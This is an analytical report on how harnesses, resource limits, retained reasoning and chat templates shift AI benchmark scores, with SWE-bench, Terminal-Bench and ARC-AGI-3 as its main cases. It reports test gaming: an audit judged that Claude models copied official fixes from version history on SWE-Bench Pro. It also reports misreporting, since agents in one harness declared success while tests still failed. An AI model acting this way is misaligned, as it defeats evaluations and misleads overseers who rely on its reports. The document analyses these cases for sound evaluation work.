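Developers of coding agents already adjust their edit tools to the model. OpenCode, an open-source agent, originally used search and replace for every model. Performance dropped noticeably when users ran OpenAI's GPT-5 models in it, according to *Codex Models in Third-Party Harnesses* (2026). OpenCode's developers then added a patch tool for GPT models and kept the old tools for Claude and other models. Two models tested "in OpenCode" may therefore be using different edit tools, even though the results table lists the same harness for both. Cursor gives every model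 its own instructions and tools, on the grounds that models may favour patterns they saw in training, and tunes these instructions and tools on an internal benchmark.

### Limits on memory and time

An agent that installs software and runs tests also depends on the computer it works on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Testers can guarantee that amount and let the agent temporarily exceed it, or they can make it both a guarantee and a limit, shutting down the task as soon as the agent exceeds it.

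Anthropic had been using the strict method, and up to 6% of tasks failed because of errors in the computing environment. It then ran one Claude model in one harness under six settings, from the strict limit to no limit. The share of tasks that failed this way fell from 5.8% under the strict limit to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources, and to 0.5% with no limit.

Raising the resource limit to as much as three times the recommended level barely changed the success rate, because most of the agents that crashed were not on course to solve the task anyway. Removing the limit entirely then reduced errors by only 1.6 percentage points but raised the success rate by almost four, because the extra resources made different solutions possible, such as installing large software packages or running tests that need a lot of memory. In total, the success rate was six points higher with no limit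 than with the strict limit (p < 0.01).

A memory limit could favour one model over another. The task bn-fit-modify requires the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some models begin by installing a standard set of data science packages and run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, and stay within the limit. Anthropic argues that tight limits favour agents that use few resources, while generous limits favour agents that can exploit heavy tools.

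The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that limits affect scores. The six-point gain comes from a single Claude model. Anthropic found gains of varying size in its other models and has not rigorously tested models from other companies. This variation is consistent with a model-specific effect, but Anthropic gives no scores that show a limit changing a ranking. The effect also depends on the benchmark. Five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points on 227 SWE-bench problems, which involve repairing real software projects and need less memory.

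Later versions of Terminal-Bench support parts of the argument. Version 2.1 (Terminal-Bench, 2026) revised 28 tasks, eight of which had too few resources for at least one valid solution to finish reliably. Most agent-model combinations scored higher afterwards, and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most, at 12.1%. The revision also repaired outdated software and misleading instructions, so the unequal gains can't be attributed to the new resource limits alone.

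For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team followed Anthropic's method and aimed for limits loose enough not to affect scores. Every task now allows eight hours, which frontier models rarely or never exceed. Claude Sonnet 5 was an exception and sometimes reached the time and output-length limits. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. Limits that rarely affect other models can therefore still lower the score of a model that produces long outputs. The team had not turned on a setting that allows longer output, which might have helped.

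### Three models in three harnesses

Changing a whole harness alters many such choices at once. Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of 500 SWE-bench problems. They ran each combination of model and harness twice, with the same 50-step budget.

The minimal harness (H1) gave the model its full history and every tool, and did not retry failed tool calls. The improved harness (H2) summarised old steps, offered fewer tools, gave clearer error messages and retried some failures. The full harness (H3) also made the model verify its work, checked for repeated actions and could return to an earlier state.

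| Score (%) | H1, minimal | H2, improved | H3, full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

GPT leads in H1, Kimi in H2 and GLM in H3. Zhang and colleagues compare each pair of models across each pair of harnesses, and count six reversals of the lead in nine comparisons, though three of the six involve a lead of half a point.

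The method from the first section splits the variance of the nine scores into a harness effect common to all three models, a model effect that holds across harnesses, and the interaction between harness and model.

| Source | Variance (squared points) | Share of total | Square root (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | 16.7 | 88% | 4.1 |
| Interaction | 1.8 | 9% | 1.3 |
| Model | 0.6 | 3% | 0.7 |

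Most of the harness effect was therefore common to all three models. This shared part distorts a comparison only if the models ran in different harnesses. The model-specific part was much smaller but still three times as large as the average difference between the models, so their ranking could change even though every model improved at every step.

Zhang and colleagues summarise the grid differently, with a ratio of 7.8 between harness variance and model variance. Their harness variance is the average spread of a model's scores across harnesses, and their model variance is the average spread of a harness's scores across models. Both averages include the interaction:

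(16.7 + 1.8) / (0.6 + 1.8) ≈ 7.8

The ratio shows that the harness mattered more than the choice of model in this grid, but it doesn't show whether the harness mattered equally for all models.

These proportions largely result from the study's design. Zhang and colleagues chose the three models because they had similar scores on a coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6), so the model variance was bound to be small. They built the harnesses to range from bare to elaborate, so the harness variance was likely to be large. They don't claim that the ratio would be the same elsewhere.

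Repeating the runs changed no cell by more than one point, so run-to-run noise would account for less than 0.1 of the interaction's 1.8 squared points. Task selection is a greater concern. If every pair of cells disagreed on ten of the 100 tasks, and the disagreements were unrelated, chance in the selection would alone be expected to produce an interaction of about 2.2 squared points. The shared gain from H1 to H3 is secure for these models, but the interaction might look quite different on another 100 tasks.

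The logs show some of the reasons for the shared gain. In H1, agents often reached a plausible repair but ran out of steps, lost track of relevant information or broke something else. H2 reduced malformed output and repeated searching. The checks in H3 caught failed edits and new errors before the agent submitted its work. GLM gained nine points from those checks and Kimi only 1.5, but the logs don't show why the gains differed.

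The effect on cost differed more visibly between models. Moving from H1 to H2 cut the bill for GPT-5.4 by 35%, from $34.19 to $22.19, but raised Kimi's by 25%, from $24.29 to $30.45, although both models used fewer tokens. Whether a harness saves money can therefore depend on how the model's provider charges.

### Similar pass rates, different costs

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found much smaller differences in success. They compared three ready-made open-source harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger relative of Terminal-Bench, with one attempt per task and a limit of 15 minutes. They kept the instructions nearly the same but let each harness use its own tools, memory rules and retries.

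| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus (%) | MiniMax M2.5 (%) | Qwen: tokens per solved task | MiniMax: tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48 | 38 | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50 | 46 | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50 | 46 | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

A single model's pass rate differed by at most eight points between harnesses. The largest difference, for MiniMax in Goose and OpenCode, has a 95% interval from −18 points to zero. Qwen leads MiniMax by ten points in Goose and by four in the other two harnesses. The six-point difference between those leads has a standard error of roughly seven points, so it could easily be chance.

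Turn limits may explain this, however. Goose and OpenHands-SDK stopped after 40 turns, while OpenCode had no such limit. In Goose, eight of MiniMax's failures came at the turn limit, but only one of Qwen's did. In OpenCode, 29% of MiniMax's runs lasted at least 40 turns, compared with 12% of Qwen's. MiniMax tends to take more turns, so the same limit may cause more of its runs to fail. In OpenHands-SDK, though, each model had six failures at the limit.

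OpenCode's reported token count is about 40 times Goose's, although it averaged only about 1.2 times as many turns. The published totals work out to about 26,000 tokens per turn for OpenCode and 550 to 750 for Goose. Goose's figure is very low for a harness that has to send the model its instructions, the task and the record so far on each turn, so its total may leave out much of what it sends. Vats and Golev mention differences in token accounting as one possible cause but consider the ratio robust. The comparison between OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK is safer, because both report new and cached tokens in the same format. The ratio between those two is 1.4 for Qwen and 1.8 for MiniMax.

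Measuring computer time avoids the accounting problem. Morph (2026), a company that sells tools for coding agents, describes a September 2026 test in which the research centre imec ran two open models in three harnesses on 64 tasks. Pass rates stayed between 44% and 52%. The whole test cost about half as much in Codex as in Claude Code for GLM-5.3-Flash ($22.80 against $45.00), but only 12% less for Qwen3.8-27B ($9.00 against $10.26).

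Vats and Golev also report that each harness fails in its own way with both models. Goose tends to stop without a solution, OpenHands-SDK declares success when the tests still fail, and OpenCode runs out of time. Part of this pattern may come from how failures are labelled. A failure counts as a false declaration of success only if the agent sent an explicit signal that it had finished. Goose and OpenCode have no such failures in 200 runs, which could mean that their agents are cautious or that these harnesses don't record the signal.

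### Tracing the largest gaps

Some reported differences between harnesses are much larger. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) runs agents on nine benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary of its results on that benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent, which is built for software repairs, and 34% in the project's generalist harness. GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort scored 46% and 12%, and o4-mini scored nearly 48 points lower in the generalist harness.

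These effects are large, but they are little evidence of unfairness between the first two models. Claude leads GPT-5 by 22 points in both SWE-Agent and the generalist harness, so the interaction between model and harness is zero for this pair. The loss for o4-mini was about 14 points greater than for the others. With 50 tasks, the standard error of such an interaction is about 13 points, so even this may be noise. The gaps are a reason not to compare scores across the two harnesses, but only weak evidence that either harness favours a particular model.

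Another widely quoted pair of scores is for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. Zhang and colleagues give 45.9% in the harness from Scale AI, the benchmark's developer, and 55.4% in Claude Code. The lower figure matches the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page, which lists 45.89%, plus or minus 3.60 points.

The higher figure has no comparable source. Zhang and colleagues took it from Morph, whose page in late 2026 gave 55.4% for a DeepSeek model. A chart by Quesma (2026) lists 55.4% for Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and marks it as self-reported but doesn't identify a run.

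Augment Code and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit organisation, each tested the same model. *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro* (Joobandi, 2026) reports Augment Code's tests of three coding agents, including its own product, Auggie. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, CAIS used Terminus-2, a harness that gives the model a command line and no special tools.

| Harness for Claude Opus 4.5 | Score (%) | Source |
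|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent | 45.9 | Scale Labs |
| Claude Code | 49.8 | Joobandi |
| Cursor | 50.2 | Joobandi |
| Terminus-2 | 51.4 | CAIS |
| Auggie | 51.8 | Joobandi |
| Claude Code | 55.4 | Quesma, self-reported |

Based on runs of known origin, Claude Code adds about four points to Scale's figure, less than half the 9.5 points usually quoted. Even the four points are uncertain, because each score has a standard error of almost two points and the testers used different computers and settings. CAIS also cites a score of 51.6% from Anthropic, close to CAIS's own result in the bare harness.

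The CAIS tests contain better evidence of a model-specific effect. CAIS ran three versions of GPT-5.4 in both Terminus-2 and OpenAI's Codex.

| Model | Terminus-2 (%) | Codex (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 54.7 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3 | 50.7 | 12.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4 | 52.1 | 14.7 |

The largest model leads the smallest by 13.1 points in Terminus-2 but by only 2.6 in Codex. The difference between these gaps, 10.5 points, is nearly three times its standard error. A buyer who saw only the Terminus-2 results would conclude that the cheaper model is much worse at programming, even though it scores nearly as well in Codex.

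GPT-5 gained even more from Codex, about 25 points. Claude showed no sign of a similar handicap, since Opus 4.5 scored about the same in Terminus-2 as in Anthropic's report and Opus 4.6 scored 3.3 points higher. CAIS chose a uniform harness to make the comparison fair, but the harness seems to have held back OpenAI's models more than Anthropic's. The evidence for Claude is weaker because CAIS did not run Claude in a second harness itself.

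A flaw in a harness can also help some models more than others. SWE-Bench Pro takes its tasks from real projects, and an agent with an unrestricted command line could search a project's version history for the official fix. CAIS blocked this route. Morph describes an audit by the company Datacurve, which judged that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had cheated in this way on more than 12% of the tasks it reviewed, and did not flag GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. If that is right, leaving the history in place raises the Claude models' scores but not the GPT models'.

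Scale's own leaderboard also mixes test conditions. Its top five entries ran in mini-swe-agent, while Claude Opus 4.5 ran in an older harness. Some lower entries had a limit of 50 turns, while the rest had 250. Comparisons between developers' own reports are even less controlled. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* used the best result from three harnesses for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but OpenAI's published score for GPT-5.3-Codex.

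### Why the studies disagree

Zhang and colleagues compared similar models in very different harnesses. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*, a list of published scores from February 2026, instead covers very different models in similar harnesses. It includes five models with scores in three established harnesses.

| SWE-bench Verified score (%) | SWE-Agent | mini-swe-agent | OpenHands |
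|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.2 | 77.8 | 79.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.0 | 68.4 | 74.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 74.8 | 70.4 | 71.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 74.2 | 70.4 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 70.6 | 71.1 | 71.3 |

The same calculation as before gives the following variances for the three grids.

| Variance (squared points) | Zhang and colleagues | Vats and Golev | Wizwand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | 16.7 | 5.6 | 1.6 |
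| Model | 0.6 | 9.0 | 6.9 |
| Interaction | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Whether the harness or the model appears to matter more depends on which one the researchers varied more. Mature harnesses already include the features that separated H3 from H1, so swapping one mature harness for another changes the results less. A generalist harness on a specialised test, as in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, is closer to Zhang and colleagues' minimal case.

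The interaction is about two squared points in all three grids, but this agreement may be a coincidence. The Vats and Golev figure rests on 50 tasks with one attempt each and could be mostly noise. Wizwand's scores come from a much larger test, but Wizwand is a compiled list, which is a weaker source than a controlled experiment. An average interaction of this size also doesn't rule out a large effect on a particular pair of models. In Wizwand's list, Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads Qwen3-Coder-Next by 5.4 points in SWE-Agent and trails it by 2.7 in mini-swe-agent.

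Some of the evidence for interaction is weaker than it looks. Zhang and colleagues cite a search tool from Morph that reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro. But Morph reports that the tool added 2.1 to 2.2 points to every model tested, so it helped both models about equally. Gains that similar can reverse the order only if the models were almost exactly tied or if only one of them had the tool.

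A model's overall strength is not a reliable guide to how much it depends on the harness. Epoch AI reports that changing the harness matters more for weaker models, with differences on SWE-bench Verified of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Bölük's results and the CAIS tests of GPT-5.4 fit this pattern, perhaps because stronger models recover more easily from a badly designed tool. But Qwen3-Coder-Next has the lowest average of the five models in Wizwand's list, and its score changed by only 0.7 points between harnesses, while the score of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has the second-highest average, changed by 7.6.

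## ARC-AGI-3: a minimal harness that erased the model's reasoning

A more extreme case than the CAIS tests came to light in July 2026. It involved ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop. The official harness discarded the private reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol after every move, and people mistook the model's low score for a measure of its intelligence.

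### Games without instructions

A player of an ARC-AGI-3 game sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The first level is easy and shows how the game works, and later levels combine what the player has learned. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the Foundation's paper on the benchmark, describes 25 public games for demonstration, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for a competition.

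The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. Ten members of the public tried each game. The human baseline h for a level is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it. A model that completes the level in a actions scores

(h / a)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore earns 25%, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1%. A model can get a small bonus for beating the baseline. Later levels carry more weight: in a five-level game, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. The run ends if the model uses five times the human number of actions on a level. Reasoning doesn't count as an action.

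Under these rules, forgetting lowers a model's score sharply. A model that completes the first three of five levels and matches the human baseline on each scores 6/15, or 40%. If it needs twice as many actions because it keeps rediscovering the game's rules, it scores 10%. A model that runs out of actions on the second level scores at most about 7%.

Every frontier model scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the original scoring baseline as the second-best of ten players and gives Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 0.25%. The April version of the paper uses an easier baseline and gives the same model 0.50%.

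### The case for a minimal harness

The ARC Prize Foundation wants to measure a model's general ability, not the skill of the engineer who prepares it for the test. Someone who knows the games can raise the score by writing hints into the prompt or choosing suitable tools, even if the model is no better at anything else. To demonstrate this, the Foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. Its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, a separate list for custom harnesses, includes a "Human Intelligence Harness" with 95.3% on the public games. OpenClaw, an agent harness that the Foundation adapted to the games and equipped with memory and code tools, scored 5.2%.

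According to The Decoder, Chollet also argues that a generally intelligent system shouldn't need hand-written prompts, because ordinary people can handle these games without instructions or tools.

The paper supports this with an experiment at Duke University. Researchers there built a harness while working with three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. The harness let the model write Python code to search the record of its past actions instead of rereading all of it. ARC Prize then tried the harness on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with and without the harness.

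The Duke team's harness helped enormously on TR87 and not at all on BP35. ARC Prize concludes that a specially built harness works on games its designers have seen but not on new ones, and The Decoder likewise describes TR87 as a known game and BP35 as an unfamiliar one. But according to the paper, the team worked with three other games, so both of these were new to the designers. The difference between the two results is a good reason to distrust an average from a few games, but it is poor evidence that the harness depended on prior knowledge of the games.

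The 97.1% also suggests that much of Claude's difficulty with TR87 lay in using its own history, although running code may have helped in other ways. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alexis Fox, one of the Duke harness's designers, and co-authors won the competition's best-paper prize. Their method gives a model a complete record of what it saw and did and lets it search that record with code.

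The program that ran the games for the official leaderboard was a harness, although the April paper describes the leaderboard as using none. The program's memory rules became the subject of the dispute.

### What happened between two moves

The official instructions tell the model to win the game and to reply with an action. They end with "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." But for a model that reasons in private, the reply is only the visible part of what it writes. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, plans in private messages and then gives a short reply.

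OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how the harness treated Sol. Each turn went roughly as follows:

1. The harness sent Sol the instructions, the record so far and the current grid.
2. Sol reasoned in private about the rules and its plan.
3. Sol replied with brief notes and an action.
4. The harness carried out the action and kept the reply and the new grid, but discarded the reasoning.
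5. If the record had grown beyond 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest messages.

On each turn, Sol could see its earlier moves and notes but not the reasoning behind them. It had to reinterpret the game before every move, which took a lot of reasoning and made it hard to keep a consistent strategy.

The deletion rule then also removed the moves. One grid has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, 175,000 characters hold only about 42 grids. Level 6 of vc33 takes about 50 actions, so a model could lose the beginning of a long level before finishing it. By then it would also have lost the easy first level that introduced the rules.

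These rules suit some models better than others. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning still in the conversation, and ChatGPT and Codex work the same way. Training therefore put little pressure on Sol to copy every useful conclusion into its visible reply. A model that usually writes out its reasoning in its replies would presumably lose much less in this harness, which keeps the replies.

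### OpenAI's rerun

Sol's official score was 7.8%, up from 0.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. In the newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto called the result "scandalously bad and scandalously good". The low score puzzled OpenAI because Sol had completed Pokémon FireRed and solved open problems in mathematics.

OpenAI says that ARC Prize's work on failed games prompted it to look more closely. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game and had coding agents compare it with the models' recorded reasoning. This method can locate a model's mistakes, but it doesn't necessarily show whether the model made them because it could no longer see its earlier reasoning.

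OpenAI reran the public games with two settings from its Responses API, a newer interface for developers. The first, retained reasoning, keeps the model's private reasoning available in later steps. The second, compaction, replaces the history with a summary when it gets too long, whereas the official harness deletes the oldest part.

| GPT-5.6 Sol | Games | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Official harness | 55 semi-private | 7.8 |
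| Official harness | 25 public | 13.3 |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 25 public | 38.3 |

Only the last two rows show the effect of the settings, because the 7.8% score comes from different games. On the public games, Sol's score nearly tripled while it wrote a sixth as many output tokens. Each public game counts for at most four points, so a 25-point gain requires improvement on at least seven games. OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

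The rerun is limited evidence. OpenAI was testing its own model and did not publish a score for either setting alone. The results show that the official harness understated what Sol could do, but OpenAI tested no other company's model, so they don't show whether the harness affected rival models less.

### Did Claude get to keep its reasoning?

Five days before OpenAI published its rerun, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 set the official record. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this with Sol's 38.3%, but the two scores probably come from different sets of games. ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of scores by model, puts Claude's 30.16% in the same column as Sol's 7.78%, which comes from the semi-private set. Claude also ran only at high reasoning effort, because there was little time for testing,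 while Sol ran at the maximum.

There is also no reliable way to convert one kind of score into the other. The April paper describes the public games as easier than the private ones, but ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* now describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. Sol did better on the public games in the official harness, but one model's results aren't enough to show which set is harder in general.

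More importantly, the official harness may have preserved Claude's reasoning. If it did, part of Claude's 22-point official lead over Sol came from Claude keeping its earlier reasoning while Sol lost its own. The Decoder reports that the dispute was about whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked features already present in Claude's. ARC Prize's page on Claude Opus 5 lists the effort level and scores but not how the harness handled reasoning, so whether it preserved Claude's is still unknown. Even if the harness discarded both models' reasoning, this could have lowered their scores by different amounts.

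Evidence suggests that the official score understated Claude too. Strands Agents, a developer of software for building agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in Strands' own harness, which let the model search a log of the game and write and run scripts. These tools change much more than memory, so the result can't show how retained reasoning alone would have affected Claude's score.

Other researchers built harnesses specifically for the games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against what happened and use it to plan. Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.3% in the official harness. Two Claude models together scored 98.98%. When a game's score was below 80, the researchers reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the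 higher score, which somewhat inflates these results.

In his reply to OpenAI, Chollet rules out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, which would exclude the one by Zeng and colleagues. He allows general API settings that weren't created for ARC-AGI-3 and that every API user can turn on. Retained reasoning and compaction meet both conditions. The Decoder interprets his reply as a concession that the official test had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

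Chollet acknowledged that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but considers this acceptable if testers report the settings and costs clearly. His rule is easy to apply to an API switch but harder to apply to a harness like Strands, which combines a general agent loop and ordinary tools with code that prepares the ARC-AGI-3 grid and keeps a log of the game.

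### GPT-6 Astra under both harnesses

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and a model can carry forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that the developer designed for its model, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it replies.

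| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | $26,098 | $17,332 |

Scores vary by 45.2 points across reasoning effort levels in the Standard harness, but by only 3.2 points with the Provider Adapter. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort.

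With the Provider Adapter, effort thus had almost no effect on the score, partly because the score was already near its maximum. Effort still affected cost. Each increase made the run cheaper, and the run at maximum effort cost about a quarter less than the run with no effort. Even the most expensive Provider Adapter run cost less than the cheapest Standard run.

The no-effort result also complicates the lost-reasoning explanation. If the model does no private reasoning, there is none to preserve, yet the adapter still raised its score by 61.5 points. Most of that gain must come from something else, probably how the adapter keeps the visible game history. Retained reasoning may matter more at higher effort, but the table doesn't show its effect separately from that of compaction. ARC Prize would have to run the games with each feature on its own to separate them.

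In the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort. These are single runs, but at least ten of the 55 games must have gone better to produce the difference. Without private reasoning, Astra may have done its thinking in the visible text, which it could keep as notes. At low effort, some of that thinking would have moved into private messages, which the harness discarded. Comparing how much Astra wrote in its notes at each level would test this.

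ARC Prize also compared the two harnesses across the public and semi-private games. The Provider Adapter runs were about 3.66 times as fast. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens. There were up to 480 possible combinations (80 games at six effort levels), so the token comparison leaves out most of the games on which Astra did badly with the Standard harness.

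Spending limits may be another hidden difference in test conditions. The testing policy caps each semi-private run at $10,000, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems below that amount, according to its notes. All 12 Astra runs exceeded the cap. If ARC Prize enforced it for other models, some of them may have had to stop early or run at a lower effort.

The best-known comparison after the launch set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%. Constantin, whose own outlet had published it, notes that the first score comes from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. The 92.1-point gap has two parts:

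62.7 − 7.8 = 54.9 points between the models in the Standard harness

99.9 − 62.7 = 37.2 points between the harnesses for Astra

The improvement from Sol to Astra is therefore large even without the adapter. This calculation assumes that September's Standard harness treated models the same way as July's official harness, but ARC Prize's descriptions differ slightly. In the April instructions, the harness carries the entire reply forward, while the September account refers to notes that the model chooses to keep.

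### Later models

ARC Prize has since tested models from other companies. The table gives each model's best published score in each of the two harnesses. The Standard scores of the three newer models come from Faisal.

| Model | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 (probable) | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100.0 | 29.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 | 37.2 |
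| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 | 47.7 |

ARC Prize's list of results gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 97.72% but doesn't name the harness. The list's scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon match the ones Faisal attributes to the Provider Adapter. Since Claude scored only 81.2% in the Standard harness, its 97.72% very probably comes from the adapter too.

If so, which model comes first depends on the harness. Claude leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 10.9 points in the Standard harness and trails it by 2.3 points with the Provider Adapter. This reversal could be due to chance, because ARC Prize runs each test once and 2.3 points is little more than the value of one game out of 55. Claude's lead in the Standard harness is worth about six games, so it is less likely to be luck.

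The unequal gains are also weaker evidence of a model-specific effect than they appear. With the adapter, all four models score above 97%, so the model with the lowest Standard score is bound to gain the most. Gemini's 47.7-point gain could mean that it depends unusually heavily on its developer's memory features, or that it is a weaker player in general and the adapter makes these games too easy to reveal this.

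The list of results makes such comparisons harder because it doesn't label the harnesses, though the testing policy promises a clear label for each. Sol's 7.78% from July is in the same ARC-AGI-3 column, the only one in the list, as GPT-6.2's 100%. The list also gives 72.44% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 35.00% for Gemini 3.8 Flash without showing which harness produced either score.

### Which harness is fairer?

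ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a way to compare companies directly. The harness gives each model all the information it needs to solve the game and lets it decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should be able to succeed under these conditions. A practical argument for the Standard harness is that testers can read a model's notes but can't see the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves. When they use the adapter, they have to trust that the company's software does only what the company says.

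That argument has limits, because commercial models are partly hidden in either harness. The April paper acknowledges that a model might use its own tools behind the API without the tester's knowledge. It also predicts that companies will build good ideas from harnesses into their products, as OpenAI did with step-by-step reasoning in its o1 model. Companies have already built in retained reasoning and compaction, so a tester who turns them off is testing a product that few customers use.

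OpenAI recommends comparing models using tests with retained reasoning and compaction, because these settings match how its models work in ChatGPT and Codex. This is reasonable advice for testing OpenAI's models, but comparisons between companies would be fair only if every other model also ran with the features its own developer provides, which is the purpose of the Provider Adapter.

Comparing models with people is another reason to preserve the reasoning. ARC Prize's policy is to give humans and AI systems the same test as far as possible. Its human testers had no scratch pad, but they could remember what they were thinking a move earlier. A model in the Standard harness can take notes but loses its earlier reasoning. Neither harness reproduces the human conditions exactly, though the Provider Adapter seems closer. ARC Prize relied on a Provider Adapter run when it reported that Astra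 had used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

The Standard harness also tests note-taking. Astra developed a compressed notation for recording positions, rules and unfinished plans, and ARC Prize found its notes unusually precise and dense. This may be one reason it did so much better than Sol in that harness. Good notes would help an agent in any product that loses part of its history. But a low score in the Standard harness doesn't show whether a model failed to understand the game or understood it but didn't write enough down.

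The Standard harness separates the three newest models in the table better than the adapter does. Their Standard scores span 31 points, while their adapter scores are all within three points of one another. Anyone ranking these models on ARC-AGI-3 therefore has to use the Standard scores and accept that the ranking depends partly on how well each model takes notes.

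## Model access: chat templates, interfaces and hosting companies

OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by changing two settings in the interface to the model. Every harness depends on such an interface, and on two other layers that rarely appear in results tables. The interface, or API, carries messages between the harness and the computers that run the model. A chat template turns those messages into the sequence of tokens the model expects. A hosting company runs the model, with its own software and limits. The developer of a closed model controls most of this, but anyone can run an open-weight model, so a dozen hosts may offer the same one.

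### One question in two chat templates

A chat model receives a conversation as one sequence of tokens. Special tokens mark where each message starts and ends, and a label gives its author's role, such as "user" or "assistant". These conventions vary between model families. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) had to use a different template for each of its five models, including ChatML for Qwen2.5.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models use a format called harmony. The following table shows how the two formats present the question "What is 2 + 2?" and the answer "2 + 2 = 4."

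| Part of the sequence | ChatML (Qwen models) | Harmony (gpt-oss) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the question | Start marker, "user", new line | Start marker, "user", content marker |
| After the question | End marker, new line | End marker |
| Cue for the reply | Start marker, "assistant", new line | Start marker, "assistant" |
| Private reasoning | Between two "think" tags in the reply | In a separate message labelled "analysis" |
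| Answer | After the second tag | In a new message labelled "final" |
| End of the reply | End marker | Return marker |

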